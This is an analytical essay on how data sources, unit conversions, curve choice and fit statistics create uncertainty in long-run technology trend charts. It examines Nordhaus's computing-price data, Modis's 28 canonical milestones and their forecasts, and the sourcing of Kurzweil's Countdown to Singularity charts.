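# Data sources and error bars in long-run technology trend curves

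## What long-run trend curves are made of and where error enters

A long-run trend curve is a line drawn through measurements spanning decades, centuries or even billions of years, usually to extend the trend into the future. The measurements can be of almost anything that can be dated, such as the price of computing, world population or the gaps between major events in evolution. Most of these charts have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor.

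Forecasters use such curves to argue that change is accelerating, meaning that the percentage rate of growth is rising. Some also argue that the acceleration leads to a singularity, a date at which growth becomes infinite or, more loosely, at which history breaks with everything before it. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that accelerating technology "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity". *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, contains one of the best-known charts of accelerating change. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made both claims famous and put the singularity in 2045.

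### One machine, from army survey to forecast

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the economist William Nordhaus, includes a chart of computing power that names ENIAC, an early electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army. The primary record for the machine is Weik's survey of computers for the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory. Weik listed an addition time of 200 microseconds, a multiplication time of 2,800 microseconds, a cost of about $750,000 and an acceptance test in 1946. John McCallum later listed the same machine in his table *cpu performance* with a date of 1945 and a cost of $487,000. Weik and McCallum may have counted different things. For example, only one of them may have included later equipment in the cost.

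Weik dates ENIAC a year later than McCallum does and gives a price 1.54 times as high. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, reports that computing per dollar has grown roughly tenfold every five years since the 1940s. At that rate, one year of growth is a factor of 1.58, so switching from McCallum's date and price to Weik's lowers ENIAC by a factor of 2.4 relative to the trend. Weik's entry also mixes periods. The acceptance date is 1946, the reliability figures are for 1954 and 1955, and 100 of the 120 words of memory are magnetic core, which Weik priced separately as additional equipment.

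Next comes conversion to a common unit. Counting additions alone, ENIAC did 5,000 operations a second. Moravec's formula, which Nordhaus reproduces, also takes in multiplication, memory and word length:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × add time + multiply time)/8]

For ENIAC, the denominator is 525 microseconds, which gives about 1,900 operations a second, 2.6 times slower than its rate of additions. The uncertainty about memory size hardly matters here because the formula uses the logarithm of memory, so going from 20 words to 120 raises the result by less than a tenth. In the formula of Kenneth Knight, a researcher at RAND, memory multiplies the result (at least as Nordhaus prints it), so the same change raises it sixfold.

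Capital cost must also be converted to an hourly figure. Nordhaus assumed that every machine runs 2,000 hours a year. ENIAC in 1955 delivered 113 good hours a week, or nearly 5,900 a year, so the assumption makes its capital cost per hour about three times too high. If the error is the same factor for every machine, it shifts the whole curve up or down without changing the slope. The slope is wrong only if actual usage changed over the decades.

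The compiler of a trend curve must also choose which machines to include. Nordhaus included 253 devices, the ones for which he could find a minimum of price and performance data. For the years before 1940, he gathered performance figures on 32 technologies and considered the data on 12 of them reasonably reliable. ENIAC never had a market price, since the university built one machine for one customer, so any figure for it on a price chart is a construction cost. Including only the best machine of each year also produces a different line from including every machine on sale.

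Once a table exists, other people copy it. AI Impacts compared four long-run series on computing prices and found that two of them rest on Moravec's data; it suspected that the others drew on similar sources. Agreement between series that copy the same data is not evidence that the data are right. Kurzweil's source note for his chart of calculations per second per $1,000, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, lists Moravec's data among web timelines, magazine articles and histories, but doesn't show which source he used for which machine. The same list appears under *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, the chart in which he extends the line forward.

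The last step, the forecast, requires choosing a curve. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) rated the retina at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) and multiplied by 100,000 to get 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Personal computers in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so they had to improve by a factor of a million, or twenty doublings. Moravec believed that the doubling time had been two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, eighteen months in the 1980s, and one year by the time he wrote. Extending each of these rates from 1997 gives a brain-level personal computer in 2037, 2027 or 2017, and the date is earlier still if the doubling time keeps shrinking. (Moravec himself predicted the 2020s in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).) The choice of which stretch of the curve to extend therefore changes the date by up to twenty years, whereas a threefold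 error in the 1997 starting point would change it by about three years at most.

### Four curves

Nearly every forecast in this field uses one of four curves. In the formulas below, t is time, y is the quantity that grows, and the other letters are constants the forecaster fits to the data.

| Curve | Formula | Linear axes | Logarithmic vertical axis only (semi-logarithmic) | Both axes logarithmic, plotted against time left before t* | Finite singularity date |
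|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y = A·e^(rt) | Ever steeper rise | Straight line | Rises, then flattens | None |
| Double exponential | y = A·e^(B·e^(kt)) | Much steeper rise | Bends upward | Rises, then flattens | None |
| Hyperbolic | y = C/(t* − t) | Climbs towards a vertical wall at t* | Bends upward, vertical at t* | Straight line | t* |
| Logistic | y = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))) | S-shape with ceiling M | Straight at first, then bends over and levels off | Rises, then flattens | None |

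Exponential, double exponential, hyperbolic and logistic curves differ in their percentage rate of growth. In an exponential, the rate is a constant, r. In a double exponential, the rate itself grows exponentially, but y remains finite at every date. In a hyperbola, the rate is 1/(t* − t), so y doubles each time the time left before t* halves. With forty years left, y doubles in twenty years, then in ten, then in five, and it doubles infinitely many times before t*. In a logistic, the rate falls towards zero as y approaches its ceiling.

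Linear axes are a poor choice for judging long-run trends because they make an exponential seem to have a "knee" where it takes off. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) drew the same exponential at four vertical scales, and the knee moved from time 70 to time 7. On a semi-logarithmic chart, the knee disappears.

Double-logarithmic axes can also mislead. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the person drawing the chart must choose a date to count back from, and a hyperbola looks straight only if that date is t*. The axis also stretches the last few years before the chosen date without limit, so every curve that stays finite flattens there.

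Moravec's computing data bend upward on a semi-logarithmic chart, and he correctly called this faster than exponential. A hyperbola bends upward on such a chart, but so do a double exponential and a pair of straight segments with a break between them. Nordhaus fitted straight segments to his own data and found the main break around 1944. Only the hyperbola has a singularity, so even solid evidence of acceleration is not enough to support a singularity date.

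Modis holds that no natural process is truly exponential and that every apparent exponential is the early part of a logistic. By his figures, the exponential is 15% above the logistic when the logistic reaches 13% of its ceiling, and he thinks most readers would call that difference visible. It is visible in clean data, but if a single reading can be off by a factor of three, the gap stays within the error until the logistic reaches two thirds of its ceiling. According to Modis, Kurzweil accepts that exponentials end but places the ceilings beyond the singularity. Early data can't settle the disagreement, since both men's curves fit them.

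### Measures of fit

R² is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for, from 0 to 1. Kurzweil printed it on his exponential fits. Modis objected with an example in which the data rise steeply while the line is practically horizontal. The two correlate perfectly (R² = 1.000), though the line is nowhere near the data. Correlation measures whether two things rise in step, regardless of how steeply either one rises or how far apart they are.

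In fairness to Kurzweil, an ordinary least-squares fit chooses the slope that comes closest to the data, so it would never return Modis's flat line. But a high R² on a long semi-logarithmic chart mostly means that the quantity grew a lot. If a quantity grows tenfold every five years for sixty years, and evenly spread readings of it are typically off by a factor of three, a straight line on the chart has an R² of about 0.98. With the same growth and errors over only five years, R² drops to about 0.27. R² is also 0.98 over sixty years when the readings have no errors but the growth rate triples smoothly from beginning to end, even though the straight line, which assumes a constant rate, then misses by a factor of ten at both ends.

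Nordhaus found a similar problem with real machines. Scores on two benchmarks for thirty personal computers correlated at 0.962, yet performance per dollar improved by 38% a year on one and 24% on the other. The standard errors were 22 and 19 percentage points, so the gap may be due to chance. Eleven months of data was too little to estimate either rate precisely, even though the scores were closely correlated.

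Modis prefers to measure fit with chi-square, which divides each miss by the stated error of that data point, squares the results and adds them up. A good fit gives a total close to the number of data points. For US GDP, Modis got 1,112 with a logistic and 3,250 with an exponential, and concluded that growth was already slowing. The comparison is less decisive than the threefold difference suggests, because an exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling and so can never fit better. Even 1,112 is some fourteen times too large for a good fit, since official annual GDP figures begin in 1929 and give only about eighty points. Either both curves are wrong or the stated errors are too small.

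A confidence interval is a range for an estimated quantity, given the data and the assumed curve. AI Impacts cites one from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who found in McCallum's data that computing per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means refitting the line to many random resamples of the data. In the most recent years of their data, tenfold growth took only 3.5 years. This figure can fall outside the interval because the interval covers only the average over the whole period.

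A prediction interval is a range for a future observation. It is wider than the confidence interval for the line because it includes the scatter of new observations as well as the uncertainty in the line. Suppose someone has twelve evenly spaced readings over sixty years, again with threefold errors, and extends the line for twenty more. At two standard errors, the line is uncertain by a factor of 6 in either direction, and a single new reading by a factor of 17. Both ranges assume that growth continues at its old rate.

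### A threefold error over sixty years and over five

The factor of three is realistic, since Nordhaus reports that estimates of early machines' performance differ by as much as that. He regards everything before 1945 as subject to large errors. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of three is 0.48 orders of magnitude.

A quantity that grows tenfold every five years gains 12 orders of magnitude in sixty years. If the reading at one end is wrong by a factor of three, the estimated gain is off by 0.48 orders of magnitude, or 4%, and the forecaster reports a tenfold gain every 4.8 or 5.2 years instead of every 5. Over five years, the true gain is only one order of magnitude, so the same error is 48% of the gain, and the reported time for a tenfold gain could be anything from 3.4 to 9.6 years.

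AI Impacts notes in *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) that figures off by an order of magnitude are accurate enough to show a long-run trend but not to judge the last five years. Katja Grace (2017), who wrote about compiling the recent figures, guessed that makers of long-run charts can tolerate errors of up to three orders of magnitude. That seems too generous, because an error of that size at one end of a series spanning twelve orders of magnitude would shift the estimated rate of change by a quarter, though the chart might well look fine.

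Acceleration is much harder to measure than the average rate. The average rate comes from readings sixty years apart, and an error in either is small relative to the 12 orders of magnitude of growth between them. Detecting acceleration means comparing the rates in two shorter stretches, and the same error matters more in each because there is less growth. An error in the reading where the stretches meet also distorts both rates in opposite directions. Suppose two neighbouring decades each have two orders of magnitude of growth. If the reading between them is a third of its true value, the first decade shows 1.52 orders and the second 2.48, so growth appears to have sped up by 63%.

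More readings help, but the change in the rate remains much less certain than the average rate. Twelve evenly spaced readings with independent threefold errors determine the average rate to within about 4% (one standard error). They determine the change in the rate from start to finish only to within about a quarter of that average, an error roughly seven times larger. If the compiler copied several readings from one faulty source, the errors are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger. Nordhaus tested 235 observations for a change of trend in 1945 and every ten years after that, up to 1995. Only the changes in 1945 and 1985 were clearly different from zero.

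Short series suffer from all of these problems at once. *The Price of Progress*, a November 2025 paper on AI prices, reports generally lower estimates than the research group Epoch AI. The paper attributes the gap to three differences in method. It priced whole benchmark runs rather than tokens (the fragments of text that models process), its data start in April 2024, a year later than Epoch's, and it included almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Its series covers nineteen months, which is too short for differences in unit, period and selection to average out.

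## Modis's thirteen lists and their 28 canonical milestones

The longest trend curve in this field starts at the Big Bang and ends with the internet. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, asked whether change has followed a single law over that span and, if so, whether the law leads to a singularity or a slowdown. He collected thirteen lists of milestones, merged them into 28 "canonical" ones, and used the shrinking gaps between them to measure the pace of change. He concluded that the pace had just peaked. Kurzweil later used the same 28 milestones to argue for a singularity.

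### Where the dates came from

Modis first tried 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice of events could be biased, so he looked for lists that other people had made.

| List | Entries | Span (years ago) | Who set the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar | 47 | 15 billion to 0 | Modis, from the calendar |
| American Museum of Natural History | 20 | 13 billion to 508 | Modis |
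| Encyclopaedia Britannica | 16 | 3.5 billion to 0 | Source |
| University of Arizona teaching site | 17 | 4 billion to 0 | Source |
| Paul Boyer, Nobel laureate in chemistry | 25 | 15 billion to 100 | Modis |
| Barrow and Silk, *Scientific American* | 23 | 20 billion to 100,000 | Source |
| Jean Heidmann, *Cosmic Odyssey* | 12 | 15 billion to 400 | Source |
| UCLA symposium on the history of life | 18 | 4.6 billion to 2 million | Source |
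| Phillip Tobias, palaeoanthropologist | 23 | 16 million to 5,000 | Source |
| David Nelson, biochemist, University of Memphis | 22 | 4.5 billion to 59,000 | Source |
| *The First Humans*, edited by Burenhult | 23 | 60 million to 35,000 | Source |
| Chart based on *From Lucy to Language* | 14 | 4.4 million to 100,000 | Source |
| Modis's own list | 25 | 15 billion to 5 | Modis |

Modis gives the total as 302 dates. The appendix has 285 entries, at least in a web reprint of the paper. Modis left out two of those because they lie in the future (Boyer's list ends with the disappearance of humans).

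Only Boyer and Modis set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. The other compilers had different purposes, and most of their lists end long before modern times. Modis himself set every date in the last 250 years, apart from entries that stand for the present day.

Sagan's calendar compresses the history of the universe into one year, so a day stands for 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. Fourteen of his entries, from the start of the Cambrian to the first hominids, are one calendar day apart, and the last eleven, from the first dynasties to the space age, are one second apart. The spacing of more than half of the list therefore matches the calendar's units. Modis suspected that Sagan was filling each day or second with whatever happened in it. Even so, the description of canonical milestone 23, which combines the invention of zero,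 the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests, comes from one of the one-second entries.

The thirteen lists are also not fully independent. Boyer sent his without dates, and in the appendix its dates for the first humans (2.6 million years ago) and widespread stone tools (1.7 million years ago) are identical to Sagan's. By 2012, Modis had acknowledged that Boyer's list and his own were "heavily biased by the other twelve". He added that some of the data came from weak sources, such as a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

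Two dates in the reprinted appendix look wrong by a factor of ten. The museum's list dates anatomically modern humans to 15,000 years ago, whereas Britannica dates them to 100,000, Tobias to 110,000 and Burenhult's book to 200,000. Heidmann's list dates writing to 40,000 years ago, against 5,000 to 6,300 in four other lists. Whoever retyped the paper for the web may have introduced both errors.

The canonical dates help show which of these errors mattered. An entry at 15,000 years ago should have moved the milestone for either the first cities or agriculture. But the first cities are at 11,000, the exact average of one of Sagan's entries and one of Modis's, and agriculture is at 19,200, close to Sagan's 19,000, so Modis probably never used the 15,000 figure. He probably did use Heidmann's 40,000 for writing. The six entries between 29,000 and 40,000 years ago average 35,700, close to the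 canonical 35,800 for rock art, and without Heidmann's they average 34,800. An error of a thousand years there makes little difference to the curve.

### From dates to a measure of complexity

Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that widen going back into the past, choosing the buckets so that each would catch one cluster. He used the average date of each cluster as the date of a canonical milestone. For example, thirteen entries between 66 and 38 million years ago average 54.6 million, which became the canonical date of the asteroid collision. The lists that mention the extinction of the dinosaurs mostly date it to 65 or 66 million years ago, but the rest of the cluster consists largely of early primates.

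Some clusters make odd milestones. Milestone 10, "first humanoids/first hominids", is dated to 28.5 million years ago, the average of the dates for "small mammals, humanoids" on the Arizona site and for some extinct primates in Burenhult's book. Modis's own list dates the first hominids to 6 million years ago. Agriculture counts twice, because Sagan's date for it went into milestone 19 and Modis's date of 10,000 years ago went into milestone 20.

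Much of the regularity comes from how Modis sorted the dates. His buckets widen by a roughly constant factor, so taking one date from each produces dates whose gaps shrink by a roughly constant factor. The lists do crowd towards the present, since otherwise the recent buckets would be empty. Modis defended the buckets as a natural choice because the clusters had become obvious when he plotted the dates on ordinary graphs at several scales.

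The next step turns gaps into complexity. Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the change in complexity it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, then

ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

where ΔCᵢ is the complexity that milestone i adds, I is the common importance and ΔTᵢ is the gap to milestone i + 1. Twenty-eight milestones give 27 values, because nobody can calculate the last one until the next milestone arrives. Modis also rescaled the lists so that those with more entries for a given period didn't count for more.

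Modis calculates the change in complexity, ΔC, as just the inverse of the gap between milestones, without measuring any property of cells, cities or machines. The results therefore depend on the assumption that the milestones are equally important. Modis argued that milestones of the highest rank differ little in importance relative to their average. That would be reasonable if the list makers had applied the same standard to every period. If they included recent events more readily, the recent gaps are too short and the acceleration is partly an illusion. Modis raised this possibility himself in 2012, after a friend told him that Facebook was as important as the internet. He wondered whether fading memory alone could explain the whole pattern.

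Modis then plotted complexity against milestone number instead of date, so an exponential curve on his plot does not mean exponential growth in time. In his exponential fit, each gap between milestones is about 47% of the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total and the milestones converge on a finite date. In calendar time the curve is therefore a hyperbola, and Korotayev (2018) later treated such data that way in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*.

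### The error bars and the two fits

Modis took one standard deviation of the entries in a cluster as its error. When a cluster had only one entry, such as those for milestones of the last hundred years, he "arbitrarily" assigned it the average error of the other clusters.

Neither rule measures how well anyone knows a date. The asteroid cluster has a wide spread because early primates lived at many different times, not because geologists disagree about the asteroid by millions of years. Historians know the dates of the transistor and the first atomic bomb to the day, but choosing one date to represent the whole cluster is a matter of taste, and an average borrowed from fossils and cave paintings doesn't measure the uncertainty in that choice.

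Modis fitted two curves to the 27 values:

- exponential: ΔC = e^(0.7554x − 23.749), with a chi-square of 28.3 on 25 degrees of freedom
- logistic life cycle: ΔC = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))], with a chi-square of 20.2 on 24 degrees of freedom

Here x is the milestone number, and the degrees of freedom are the number of data points minus the number of fitted constants. The life cycle is the slope of a logistic curve, so it is bell-shaped and peaks at x₀. Modis found M = 0.1375, α = 0.7735 and x₀ = 27.89, which puts the peak around 1990. He reported confidence levels of 30% for the exponential and 70% for the logistic. Each is the chance that a correct curve would miss the data by at least as much as the fitted curve does. Both curves are acceptable by this test.

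His case for the logistic is actually stronger than those percentages suggest. Since an exponential is a limiting case of a logistic, the fair comparison is how much the extra constant improves the fit. If the errors are right, a drop of 8.1 in chi-square would happen by chance less than once in 200 tries. The difficulty is the errors, and especially the errors of the recent points, where the curves part. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (first published in 2022), observed that the two fits are about equally good except at the most recent point. The published formulas and the canonical dates give these gaps, in years:

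| From | To | Actual gap | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance | Industrial revolution | 316 | 276 | 210 |
| Industrial revolution | Modern physics | 123 | 130 | 108 |
| Modern physics | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | Internet | 45 | 29 | 42 |
| Internet | Next milestone | Unknown in 2002 | 13 | 38 |

The exponential is closer for the first two gaps and the logistic only for the 45 years before the internet.

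Refitting the curves shows how much depends on those 45 years. An ordinary least-squares fit to the logarithms of the 27 gaps, weighted equally, reproduces Modis's exponential almost to the last digit. He therefore seems to have fitted it without using his error bars, in which case an exponential could reach a chi-square below 28.3. The published logistic comes from a different procedure. With equal weights, it fits worse than the exponential, with squared residuals totaling 4.2 instead of 3.8. The best-fitting logistic lowers the total to 3.6, but its extra constant would produce that much improvement over the exponential by chance about three times in ten.

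The bend disappears if the last gap is removed. That gap differs from the exponential by a factor of 1.6, and the typical gap differs by a factor of about 1.5. Four other gaps, all from thousands of years ago or more, differ by clearly more.

The assigned error then decides the result. For the last gap alone to account for the difference of 8.1 in chi-square, its error would have to be about 16%, or seven years. If the error is instead the typical factor of 1.5, the last gap favours the logistic by only 1.3. Seven years is also less than the freedom Modis had in choosing the date. His milestone 27 includes both the Second World War and Sputnik, so he could have put it anywhere from 1945 to 1957. With 1945, the last two gaps are 45 and 50 years and the pace is slowing. With 1957, they are 57 and 38 years and it is still picking up. (The date of milestone 28 is uncertain too. Modis has the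 human genome sequenced in 1995, but scientists announced the first working draft in 2000.)

Modis acknowledged that chi-square could not reflect all the uncertainties. It leaves out differences in importance and disputes about the date of a single event, such as the Big Bang, which his lists put anywhere from 13 to 20 billion years ago. Independently of the fit, he also considered the exponential absurd because milestones would end up days apart and all the change that can ever happen would be over by about 2026. This is a good reason not to extend the exponential indefinitely, but it doesn't show that the bend had already come by 1990.

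Modis offered one independent check, a logistic fitted to thirteen "critical transitions" that Richard Coren had compiled and a reviewer had pointed out to him. Its midpoint was around 1860. Modis called the agreement with 1990 exceptionally good for such coarse data, though also fortuitous. The fit puts the peak at transition 12.83, and 1860 is 83% of the way through the 500 years between printing and digital computing, the transitions on either side. Data this coarse can't show whether change peaked in 1860, 1990 or later.

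Mixing cosmic events with inventions has little effect on the curves. The early values are so small that, according to Modis, leaving out the first two milestones changes them only imperceptibly. For the same reason, the billions of years before humans provide almost no evidence about whether the curve is now bending. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* similarly concludes that the cumulative data could be either the first half of a logistic or the run-up to a singularity.

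### Scoring the forecasts

The logistic entries in Modis's forecast table (38, 45, 69 and so on) are gaps between successive milestones, although their column is headed "years from now". Read literally, the exponential column would put milestone 28 more than 13 years away and milestone 37 less than a week away. In the paper's text, Modis confirms the intended meaning by adding the logistic gaps up from 2000 to get 2038, 2083 and 2152. In later papers he adds the same gaps to 1995, the date of the last milestone, which gives 2033 and 2078 for the next two. Counting from 1995 is more consistent, since a gap starts at a milestone and not at the year of publication.

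The exponential predicted gaps of 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years before the next three milestones. Modis (2020) reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* that he had seen none of the three, which were due in 2008, 2015 and 2018. Two years later he counted five milestones due by 2021, still with none observed, and took this as confirmation of the logistic. The exponential failed by his count, but he was the only judge and had not set a rule in advance for what would qualify as a milestone.

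Modis (2023) counted AI as the next milestone in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, and he later dated it to 2023. The gap after the internet is therefore 28 years. The logistic forecast of 38 years was too long by a factor of 1.4, and the exponential forecast of 13.4 years was too short by a factor of 2.1, so the logistic forecast was closer.

It does well on the date but badly on the peak. The 28-year gap is shorter than the 45-year gap before it, so by Modis's formula the internet added 60% more complexity than nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor combined. In 2002 he wrote that complexity's rate of change began to fall after about 1990, but on his present data it kept rising.

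Adding the 28-year gap to the original 27 strengthens the case for some kind of bend. With equal weights again, the logistic now fits better than the exponential by a margin that would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The refitted logistic puts the next milestone around 2053. The refitted exponential puts it around 2030, with a range of 2026 to 2040 at two standard errors. If nothing as important as the internet arrives by 2040, the exponential will be hard to defend, provided someone other than the forecaster judges what is that important.

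Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, rebuilt the dataset as 128 events in 14 clusters and restricted it to humans, from the domestication of fire to AI. He kept the lists of Sagan and Boyer and his own, which he now credits jointly to himself and the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates. Two of them and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions, and he took this as tacit approval of the rest. A language model trained on existing timelines is hardly an independent source, and its milestones may give too much weight to recent technology for the same reason that those timelines do.

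The error rule also changed. A cluster with several dates now gets the mean absolute deviation, and a cluster with one date gets half the width of its bucket. The single-date rule is less arbitrary than a borrowed average, but it makes the error depend on how wide Modis made the bucket. He describes these as statistical errors only and doesn't estimate systematic ones. The predicted date of the next milestone is 2052 with all the events and 2050 with only the 56 that appear at least twice. The two-year difference shows that the result is stable under one change of selection by the same author, but it isn't an error bar.

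*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, May 2026) still forecasts the milestone for around 2050. Modis expects it to be a cluster of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He calls the method a heuristic indicator and no longer compares the logistic with an exponential. He supports the fit with an R² of 0.980 between the fitted and actual values. These values range from about 1/400,000 to 1/28, so most of them are practically zero on a linear scale. The last three gaps in his table of dates (46, 46 and 28 years) account for three quarters of the variation, and the curve has three adjustable constants, so a high R² was almost guaranteed.

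The same table shows how much the canonical dates can change. In the earlier set, *Homo sapiens* appeared 555,000 years ago and people domesticated fire 325,000 years ago. Now fire comes first, at 700,000 years, and *Homo sapiens* follows at 300,000. Some of this reflects revised fossil dates. Agriculture has moved from 19,200 years ago to 10,070 and is no longer counted twice. These changes hardly affect the latest values, but they affect how fast the early gaps shrink, and therefore how sharply the recent gaps seem to depart from the trend.

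Modis has also revised AI's place on the curve. In 2023 he put it at the start of the decline, with a contribution somewhat smaller than the internet's, but by 2026 he expected its contribution to exceed the internet's. Neither statement can be tested until the next milestone arrives, because AI's contribution depends on the gap that follows it. The estimated peak has moved from around 1990 in the first paper to around the present in the latest, as one would expect if the data cannot yet locate it.

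Modis has also made logistic forecasts of quantities that other people measure, and these are easier to score. The best one in his 2012 chapter fitted an S-curve to AIDS data up to 1988, when others feared catastrophe, and predicted that AIDS would peak at 2.3% of all deaths in the United States. The share levelled off near that figure by 1995 and then declined. His 1980s chart of the world's energy sources was less accurate. It predicted that coal would continue to lose share while natural gas took over from oil, but twenty years later coal had held its share at the expense of gas.

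His forecast for the internet was further off. In 2005 he argued that the rush was over, and in the 2012 chapter he repeated that use outside the US and the EU would rise from 18% of the population to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that about 5.5 billion people were online in 2024. Even if that included everyone in the US and the EU, more than 60% of the rest of the world was online, nearly twice the ceiling. Modis had allowed for growth beyond 33% in a second S-curve, once Africa, China and India had the infrastructure, but he wrongly expected it to come only after a lull of about a decade.

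## Kurzweil's Countdown to Singularity charts

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) opens his case for accelerating change with four milestone charts on consecutive pages. The first two show events that Kurzweil chose himself, and they have their own list of sources. Only the last two use Modis's data. Modis overlooked this in 2006 when he wrote that all the data for the chapter's graphs came from two of his articles.

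### What the charts plot

| Page | Title | Events | Time axis | Kurzweil's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Countdown to Singularity, logarithmic plot | 22 labels, from life to the personal computer | Logarithmic | Change has accelerated continually |
| 18 | Countdown to Singularity, linear plot | The same data | Linear | Most key events are very recent |
| 19 | Paradigm Shifts for 15 Lists of Key Events | Fifteen milestone lists | Logarithmic | The trend does not depend on his choice of events |
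| 20 | Canonical Milestones | Modis's clusters, from the Milky Way to DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy | Logarithmic | The trend remains once the noise is gone |

All four charts plot time to next event on a logarithmic vertical axis. On page 18, "linear" refers only to the dates. On page 17, the gaps shrink from two billion years (from the origin of life to cells) to fourteen years (from the personal computer to the World Wide Web), a factor of more than 100 million. Kurzweil calls the line "reasonably straight" and sees biological evolution leading directly into technology.

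Kurzweil concludes from the four charts that order and complexity are growing exponentially, but the charts contain only dates and the gaps between them. According to Modis, Kurzweil pointed out that complexity sometimes fell between milestones, for example after mass extinctions, while the gaps kept shrinking. Modis replied that by the next milestone the world was always more complex than before the extinction. Neither man had an independent measure of complexity to settle the matter. A straight line on two logarithmic axes also doesn't indicate exponential growth.

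### The sources of the Countdown chart

The book's website has a source page for the *Countdown to Singularity* charts on pages 17 and 18. The page has 25 entries, mostly research papers on fossils and early humans, plus a few websites and reference books. No entry includes the milestone it supports or the date Kurzweil took from it.

The order of the entries helps match them to events on the chart, because they run roughly from the origin of life to the present. Most titles also suggest the event. A paper on an amniote-like skeleton from Scotland presumably supports "Reptiles", and one on an early relative of mammals supports "Class Mammalia". The chart places "Art, early cities" before agriculture, but the only entry about dwellings at that point in the list describes a Stone Age hut in Israel. If this is the source for early cities, the label is wrong.

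The most recent events have the thinnest sourcing. The five from printing to the personal computer seem to rest on two works, a general encyclopedia of science and technology and the Computer History Museum's online timeline. The encyclopedia must contain hundreds of inventions, and the list includes no reason for choosing these five.

Matching the cited titles to events doesn't show where the dates came from. For example, the origin of life has three entries that cite five publications, and Kurzweil doesn't indicate which one he used for the date or whether he averaged them. The chart shows no error range for any date.

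The list may also be newer than the chart. Korotayev found an earlier version of the chart in Kurzweil's 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, with no source given. Eleven of the 25 works on the website came out in 2002 or later, so they can't be sources for the 2001 version. Kurzweil may have updated his dates as new research appeared, or he may have looked for references to support dates he already had.

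Korotayev called the source of the page 17 data "entirely obscure". That is too harsh, because the web list lets anyone look up the works. But he was right that he couldn't reconstruct the exact series of dates he needed to fit a curve. He thought the page 17 series looked a bit more convincing than the canonical milestones, but he analysed the canonical ones because Modis had published every date. His fit therefore tests Modis's data, not the Countdown chart.

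### Counting the independent lists

The chart on page 19 combines the thirteen lists that Modis collected, Coren's critical transitions, and a series labelled "Modis 2003". Modis identifies the last as the average of thirteen of the others. It appears to be the canonical milestones. If so, page 20 replots on its own a series already included on page 19, and Kurzweil's statement that it reveals "again the same progression" is true but adds no evidence.

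Modis complained that any "hard-core scientist" would have checked the data or estimated the uncertainties, and that Kurzweil did neither. He also accused Kurzweil of boasting of fifteen independent sources when one was an average of the rest. In the passage about the chart, Kurzweil calls the fifteen lists "different" and doesn't call them independent, though his argument works only if they are. He plots the lists separately, so readers can see how much they scatter, but he doesn't quantify the scatter.

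Removing the average leaves fourteen lists. Modis also rules out Boyer's list and his own, which leaves twelve (eleven of his original thirteen, plus Coren's transitions). Twelve is an upper limit on the number of independent lists, because the compilers may have relied on the same textbooks. Modis admits that he "did not succeed very well" in finding independent sources.

By Modis's count, only Sagan's list covers the whole period from the Big Bang to the internet with its own dates, and much of the spacing between those dates comes from the units of Sagan's calendar. The other lists cover only part of the period, and the long line on page 19 is largely made up of partial lists joined together.

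Splicing lists together can produce acceleration by itself. Apart from Sagan's, each of the twelve lists has between 12 and 23 entries, but the periods they cover differ enormously in length. Barrow and Silk list 23 entries over 20 billion years, an average gap of about 900 million years. The chart based on *From Lucy to Language* has 14 entries over 4.3 million years, an average gap of about 330,000 years. Even if every compiler had spaced the events evenly, the lists about recent periods would have much shorter gaps, because people tend to write lists of about twenty items. This can't be the whole explanation, since entries also get closer together towards the present within the longer lists, but it makes the combined trend look stronger than the evidence in any one list. Modis made much the same complaint, writing that specialists' lists give uneven weight to different periods.

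### Kurzweil's defence

Kurzweil expected the lists to disagree because their authors date the same event differently and choose events by different criteria. He says plotting all the lists together should therefore "thicken" the trend line, but he considers the overall trend very clear.

Lists of events by other people also show shrinking gaps, which is a good answer to the suspicion that Kurzweil picked his events to make a straight line. Random dating errors aren't a serious threat to the trend either, because the gaps on page 17 span about eight orders of magnitude.

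Random errors thicken the trend line, but a bias shared across the lists, such as a preference for recent events, would change its slope. The canonical milestones have less scatter than the lists they are based on, but they keep any bias the lists share.

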